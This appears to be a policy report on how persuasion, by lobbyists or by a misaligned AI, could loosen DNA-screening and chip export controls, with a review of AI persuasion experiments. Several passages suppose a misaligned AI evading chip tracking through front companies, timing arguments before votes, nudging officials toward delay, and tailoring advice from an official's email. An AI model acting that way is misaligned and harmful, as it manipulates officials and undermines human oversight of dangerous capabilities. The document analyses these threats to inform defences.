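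It is harder to say who wants weaker DNA screening. Neither NTI nor Mehta and Hopkins describe an organized campaign for it, but both favor screening and may have paid less attention to its critics. Suppliers without federally funded customers have a financial reason to resist a wider law, and researchers can reasonably complain about waiting longer for harmless orders, but so far inattention has done more visible damage to screening than either group has.

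### The bills in Congress, and the rules abroad

Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, and the House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills into one law covering every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would then review them every two years. NIST would test screening software against dangerous sequences designed with AI.

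Congress has become much more interested in screening. Mehta and Hopkins count 3 federal actions in the 12 years from 2006 to 2018 and 18 in the four years since 2022. But their count includes reports, letters and bills, and the only statute in their table is a 2022 California law on purchases by public universities. They blame the lack of federal legislation on gridlock, saying that Congress is passing fewer bills than ever and that disputes between parties and committees can block even a bill that both parties like. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. NTI's target is early in the next Congress.

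The European Union could overtake the United States on DNA screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a screening law with audits by member states, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that covers both suppliers and customers but is voluntary. New Zealand's bill might otherwise have passed, but it has stalled over a dispute about its provisions on genetically modified organisms, just as a dispute unrelated to chemical security held up the American chemical security program.

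American rules can affect foreign suppliers, which must meet them to sell to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole domestic market could plausibly reduce risk from about half the world's orders. The present policy reaches fewer orders because it covers only some American buyers. This influence also makes safeguards in different countries less independent than they look. If a foreign company screens only to keep its American customers, persuading the US government to drop the requirement could end screening in both countries.

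### How chip controls loosened

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President standing authority over exports, so chip controls don't lapse when Congress does nothing. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to invite public comment before it changes a rule. An administration can therefore tighten or loosen the controls quickly, and in 2025 the US government did both:

- January 2025: in its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy.
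- April 2025: the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed for Chinese customers.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the Biden rule, just before companies had to start complying.
- July 2025: the administration reversed itself on the H20, and Nvidia said it had assurances that it would get licenses. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.
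- December 2025: President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25%.

BIS formalized the last of these decisions in January 2026, when it moved to case-by-case review. None of the relaxations needed a vote in Congress, so anyone who wanted them had to convince only a few people in the executive branch. The same was true for anyone who wanted tighter controls, such as those Nvidia faced in April.

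A company that gives the government a share of its sales is offering money as well as making an argument, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell which mattered more.

### Nvidia's lobbying

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, led a $10 million lobbying push to sell more chips to China, according to *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* from CBS News. Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS.

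Nvidia had also lobbied Congress. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted the annual defense bill to include the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. With the White House's backing, Nvidia got the measure removed (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against the bill. Huang and Banks may have been thinking of a different campaign from the one CBS described, so the two sums shouldn't simply be added.

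Either sum is small compared with the sales at stake. Faisal reports that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, even after it stopped selling licensed H200s there. At that rate, Nvidia takes in $10 million from those chips about every nine hours. Few supporters of the controls could expect to gain a comparable amount by defending them.

The case for selling is serious. Huang argues that American companies should be allowed to compete abroad with older generations of their technology, wherever the government permits it. People who agree with him often add that a ban gives Chinese customers a reason to build a domestic rival, and that foreign sales help pay for research at home. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should keep chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid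 harming the American chip industry. An official could hold any of these views without having been manipulated.

Support for tighter controls also predated the Nvidia scandal. In July 2026 Banks got another measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version of the next defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). But the GAIN AI Act had also been part of a defense bill before Nvidia and the White House got it removed, so the new measure could still be dropped.

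### Huang's departure and return

US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, of helping Chinese buyers get restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's board at first rejected Huang's offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump publicly called for it. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Trump added that, according to the attorney general, officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). A Justice Department official repeated this about both Huang and the company in December. Nvidia says it is still investigating reports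 that a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang.

Some lawmakers have wondered whether the relationship affected policy. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, noted that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and asked how Chinese intelligence might have influenced his views. Nobody has publicly shown any such influence, and Huang has an obvious commercial reason to oppose the controls because his company earns billions from exports.

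On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which Nvidia had long denied. In his account, reported in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer, diverted chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Resisting an inspection is the kind of warning sign that BIS tells sellers to look for. Huang said that Nvidia follows the rules but can't control where chips go after others have bought them and built them into computers.

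### Congress turns toward tighter controls

Reuters counted at least four chip bills that lawmakers were promoting the week Huang resigned. By early December, three of them were on track to be included in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Attaching a control to such a bill makes it much harder for one senator to stop it the way Rand Paul stopped the chemical security program.

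According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips and give allied governments 150 days to align their rules with it. Negotiators have already softened its servicing provisions. Companies like the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but wouldn't face an outright ban.

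Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. He approved it shortly before the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico's report that he had not previously signaled support for the bills. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills.

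On 30 November, Nvidia said that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking the chips. Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept this (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The software could make smuggling harder, but someone other than Nvidia should test it, for the same reason that NIST will test DNA suppliers.

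As of 4 December, the final defense bill wasn't public. Both houses still had to pass it, and the President had to sign it.

### The scandal and the midterm elections

In 2025 a chip measure got into the defense bill, and Nvidia's lobbying helped remove it. A similar measure got in in 2026 and has survived so far. The two attempts are useful to compare because they had the same sponsor, main opponent and president, but too much else changed between them to isolate one cause.

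The scandal probably helped. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was developing a consensus for limiting chip exports, "especially in the light of recent developments," and that it "might change a few minds around here" (Morgan 2026, *Speaker Johnson says Congress developing consensus on limiting chip exports to China*). That was one leader's guess on the day Huang resigned. The bills already had supporters in both parties, and Huang's admission about smuggling gave the others a reason to act that had nothing to do with his private life. Warren made a similar distinction at the hearing, saying that the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

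The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although the President would still have to sign it. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests. The chip bills were moving through the outgoing Congress, where Republicans ran the committees, so the new members were not responsible for their progress. The election may matter more for what happens next, because Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas and hold hearings on how the Commerce Department ran the controls. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has promised to use that power.

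These events suggest that a rich industry will not always eventually weaken a control. Nvidia had money, a good argument and a president who liked its chief executive, yet within a few weeks it faced a stricter law than the one it had defeated. This was largely because of public attention, which can fade.

The details of each rule will matter once attention has moved on:

| Control | If nobody acts | Industry's position | Legal footing |
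|---|---|---|---|
| DNA policy of November 2026 | It takes full force in October 2027, if NIST has done its work | Large suppliers support it and want a wider law | Executive policy tied to federal funding |
| Current chip controls | They continue until BIS changes them | Nvidia has lobbied to loosen them | Executive rules under a standing statute |
| Proposed ban on Blackwell sales | It may end after 18 months | Nvidia lobbied against an earlier, similar bill | Statute, if the defense bill becomes law |

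If the Blackwell ban took effect in January 2027, its guaranteed period would end in July 2028. Nvidia could then make its case again, perhaps after Congress had forgotten the hearings. The 30-day review of other licenses also favors exports, because a sale could go ahead if Congress did nothing. Supporters of the controls would have to win a new fight over each license.

### A China policy is not an AI policy

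The politics of chip controls are about China. A misaligned AI that rented computers in Virginia through an American front company would break none of the new export limits, and location tracking would show the chips where they were supposed to be. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim pressed Huang about companies that rent out computing power, and Huang said identifying the final user was a real problem for Nvidia and for the world. A law that solved this problem for every renter would do more against a misaligned AI than a stricter ban on sales to China.

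Slow legislation also gives people time to prepare. Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared Washington would tighten the rules on remote access. An AI that followed the news could do the same. The bills might still help against such an AI, because they could leave fewer untracked chips and would give BIS practice in finding them.

DNA screening has less of this problem, because it works the same way no matter who places the order, and the pending bills would remove the main exemption. It is therefore better suited to the threat than chip export controls, although it is politically weaker.

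### Human lobbying and AI persuasion

Nvidia's lobbyists, Huang and senators from both parties tried to change chip policy, and companies and nonprofits pressed for DNA rules. None of the reporting describes an AI system trying to change an official's mind. The two cases show that persuasion can loosen a chokepoint within months, but they don't show that AI has done this or how well it would do it.

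Human lobbyists also had advantages that an AI might lack. Nvidia could offer the government a share of its revenue. Trump had invited Huang to join him on a trip to China in May, which gave Huang a chance to make his case in person. A misaligned AI without money, a public position or friends in the White House would have to rely much more on its arguments, or on a person who had those things.

In 2025, an AI that wanted more chips in more places could have kept quiet without persuading anyone, because Nvidia was already making the case. A defense against AI persuasion would have had nothing to stop. An AI that wanted a longer delay in DNA screening policy could have advised a few busy officials to consult more widely, and that advice would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary caution.

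People already use AI to write and read about these decisions, which makes its influence harder to isolate. Orton's article on Huang's reinstatement carries a notice that Newsweek's journalists used an AI assistant to produce it. Nothing suggests that the assistant slanted the article. Officials and their staff probably use similar tools to summarize bills and draft letters, and they don't have to publish the responses they get. Lobbyists, by contrast, must file quarterly reports on their spending and the issues they work on, which journalists can use to start investigating their influence.

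## What AI persuasion has been measured to do to voters, regulators and officials

Nobody can tell from the text of a chip rule how much an AI assistant shaped it. Experiments can isolate an AI's influence, because researchers choose at random who talks to a persuasive AI. But most of them measure the opinions of ordinary people, while a chokepoint usually depends on what a few officials and legislators do.

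### Opinions after one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this kind. UK adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues. The team counts 76,977 participants, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number of people at just over 42,000, presumably because many took part more than once. He gives the average effect as about 10 points, enough to move someone from mildly opposing a policy (40) to undecided (50). Conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a 200-word message written by the same model.

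Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Tailoring arguments to the listener added less than a point. Adapting a model specifically to persuade could do more. In one test, a small open model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. A defense that tests only the leading companies' models before release could therefore miss a small open model that someone adapts elsewhere.

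Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against skilled debaters and canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their own conversations. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI.

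| Persuader | Average shift toward the persuader's position |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

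The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and listeners were bad at telling them apart.

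This suggests a simple way to protect people in key posts. A DNA company could make customers explain a flagged order on a one-page form and refuse to discuss it by chat. An AI could still invent a convincing explanation, but it couldn't produce claims faster than the reviewer could check them.

### How quickly the effect fades

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the listeners again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. If the AI's effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost none of it would have remained after ten months, so the loss seems to slow over time, although the two sets of figures come from different models and people.

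If persuasion targets a single decision, it matters less that its effects fade. Voters may return to their old opinion within a year, but that doesn't restore a law repealed in the meantime. The American chemical security program has still not been reinstated three years after one senator blocked its renewal. If the date of a vote is known, an AI could hold its arguments until the week before.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

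*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

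The researchers point out that a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. Someone who uses one for recipes and emails may hardly ever mention economic policy, so the hidden arguments probably had few openings. They also had to be discreet, so the chatbot couldn't make the many claims that make AI so persuasive elsewhere. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of movement in opinion. At that rate, three claims over eight weeks would move opinion by about a point.

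Timing may explain some of the gap, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. People who know that someone is trying to persuade them may also report a bigger change than they feel, to please the researchers. Such overreporting can't explain everything, because some of the AI's effect in the contest with human persuaders remained months later.

The result is good evidence against the fear that a popular chatbot could quietly turn a whole country against export controls. Small effects could still matter in a close vote, since shifting opinion among 100 million users by one percentage point would change a million minds. In the earlier example, a politician consults an AI adviser about her own decisions and has often seen it be right. The result is weaker evidence about advisers like that, because the participants had no comparable reason to defer to their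 chatbot and no decisions to make.

### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 people. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

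The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. The AI also changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

An AI trying to weaken a control might therefore be able to do so without changing anyone's mind, by finding people who already dislike the control and getting them to write to their representatives. Defenders could do the same with the control's supporters if they noticed the campaign in time.

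In the contest with human persuaders, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When the team offered them another £1 four and a half months later, it detected neither effect. Signing a petition and giving to charity are real actions, but neither required anyone to break a rule or risk a job.

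### Letters to legislators

The best-known test on legislators took place in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered 17.3% of the human emails and 15.4% of the AI emails, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. Response rates did not differ on three of the six issues, according to the researchers' own account, Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

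The experiment measured replies, so it doesn't show that any legislator changed a vote. An office can answer a letter without the legislator seeing it. But an AI could write thousands of differently worded letters a day, which could mislead an office that only counts them.

### The air-quality vote in California

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, rejected rules to phase out gas-powered heating appliances. The board voted 7–5 after receiving more than 20,000 comments against the rules, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that the comments came from CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. A public affairs consultant with industry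 ties had hired the company. Environmental and health groups want officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

The decision went the way the campaign wanted, but nobody has shown that the comments caused it. If two members had voted differently, the result would have reversed, so even a small influence could have been enough. But the gas industry was also lobbying against the rules, according to LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances*. SoCalGas, the regional gas utility, had objected openly eight months earlier in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024), arguing that residents would eventually have to replace about 10 million appliances. A board member could have voted no because of that letter alone.

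AI's contribution is even less certain, because advocacy groups were sending regulators form letters in bulk long before AI could write them. The board could learn more by asking a random sample of the supposed senders whether they had agreed to the messages. It could also give less weight to the total, since 20,000 people would be only about one resident in 850 even if every comment was genuine.

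### Officials who ask an AI for advice

Some officials consult AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. The same year, New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The New Republic describes how Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, had ChatGPT write the first paragraph of an article in favor of regulating AI. Lieu had already decided what to argue. None of these cases shows that an AI's answer changed an official's decision.

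*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), the closest experiment, tested members of the public rather than officials. Its 336 participants made choices about defense spending with a chatbot's advice. The advice persuaded people when it matched their values but could backfire otherwise. A third of conservatives resisted a chatbot that advocated spending cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted one that advocated increases. A misaligned AI adviser could avoid this by learning an official's values from her email and choosing arguments to suit them, although tailoring added little in the British experiments. An official would probably know more about the subject than these participants, but she might have less time to check the advice.

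AI can also help legislators answer their mail. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments in which Kreps and Maurice Jakesch found that AI could increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal. If one AI writes a letter, a second summarizes it and a third drafts the reply, perhaps no one in the office will read the original argument. The AI that summarizes the letters could have more influence than all the AIs that write them. None of these experiments measured that influence.

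### What resists persuasion

Getting people's attention is probably the biggest obstacle to persuading the public. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in the 2026 midterms that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would lead to between 170 and 340 conversations of that length.

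Reaching people also costs money, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes this cost in its estimates. According to Simon, the paper estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At the AI prices, the $10 million that Nvidia's lawyer reportedly spent on lobbying would persuade about 130,000 to 210,000 voters, fewer than one in a thousand American adults. Officials are cheaper to target, and they are less likely to ignore a message because reading submissions is part of their job.

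Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no sign of effective AI persuasion outside experiments. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads in the midterms, measured by spending, yet did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, since an ad made with AI is very different from a conversation with an AI, and parties underperform for many reasons. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts posting against chip export controls, but Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He may be right about ordinary readers, but a congressional aide who saw the posts might overestimate how many people opposed the controls.

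Party loyalty is another obstacle to AI persuasion. In experiments during recent national elections, chatbots moved Americans by up to about four points toward the candidate they opposed, but rarely changed how anyone planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In Canada and Poland the shift was roughly 10 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports a shift of nearly 15 points among skeptics of a less partisan ballot measure. Few voters have a party position on DNA screening to fall back on, so an AI that got their attention might persuade them more easily. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on bipartisan issues with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign ads.

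Rival persuaders can undo some of the damage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories, but a later correction reversed the increase. But someone has to notice that a correction is needed, and a campaign against an obscure export rule might attract no rivals.

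People also resist when they distrust the persuader:

- DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive.
- *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief intervention gave some protection.
- *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. One version of the notice quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including an order to hide its goal.

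These results are the best evidence so far that a broad defense against persuasion can help. But a notice that quotes an AI's instructions works only if those instructions reveal the AI's aim. A misaligned AI might have instructions to be a helpful assistant, and the notice would then reassure people when it should warn them. A general warning doesn't have this weakness, but it could make people distrust honest advice too.

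Few people take an interest in technical rules, so a mass campaign against DNA screening would be difficult, but a few thousand letters would stand out. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident. An opponent might be able to stop a control that still needs funding or renewal just by raising doubts about it.

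### The missing experiments

The UK's AI Security Institute has run dozens of studies of AI influence with more than 80,000 participants, according to its review, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). But results on opinions cannot show that an AI will get a trained employee to break a duty or a legislator to change a vote, and repeating the same experiments with more people would not change that.

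Researchers also can't ethically fill this gap by secretly manipulating real people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in an online community over four months. The accounts invented identities and inferred users' age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts. Moderators and users objected that nobody had consented. The election experiments are a better model. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI, and researchers debriefed them afterward and randomized the direction of persuasion so that the experiments would not shift opinion overall.

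Researchers could test whether people will break a duty by paying professional reviewers, with their employers' agreement, to work in a mock ordering system for a month. The reviewers would consent in advance to several kinds of test, some involving deception, and could leave at any time. During the month, an AI would try to persuade each reviewer to approve an order she knew was against the rules, perhaps to rescue a stalled vaccine project. She would lose part of her pay if she approved it. Comparison groups would face a human persuader or an AI that didn't try to persuade them.

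Such a test could be fairly small, because 100 reviewers would usually be enough to distinguish a true success rate of 5% from one of 0.1%, and those rates lead to very different conclusions about persuasion defenses. The chance that no reviewer would give in is only 0.6% at the higher rate, but 90% at the lower one. A low rate would be easier to interpret than a high one, because people might break a rule in a mock system that they would never break at work. Even with a low rate, an AI that spent a year gaining someone's trust might still succeed.

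To study legislators, researchers could ask former members and their staff to act as a committee that sets budgets for a dozen fictional agencies. Each participant would have an AI adviser, randomly assigned to quietly favor cutting an inspection program, quietly favor expanding it, or have no hidden aim. Half the participants would also get a second adviser from a different developer, to test whether it helped them notice any slant. Participants would have to know that an adviser might mislead them, which would probably make them more careful than real officials. But they would have no party leaders, donors or voters to keep them from changing their minds.

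Researchers could study real legislators without trying to persuade them. A legislature that planned to give its offices AI assistants could randomize the order in which offices receive them. With the offices' consent, researchers could compare the assistants' bill summaries with the bills and check whether mistakes in the summaries turned up in members' speeches, amendments and votes.
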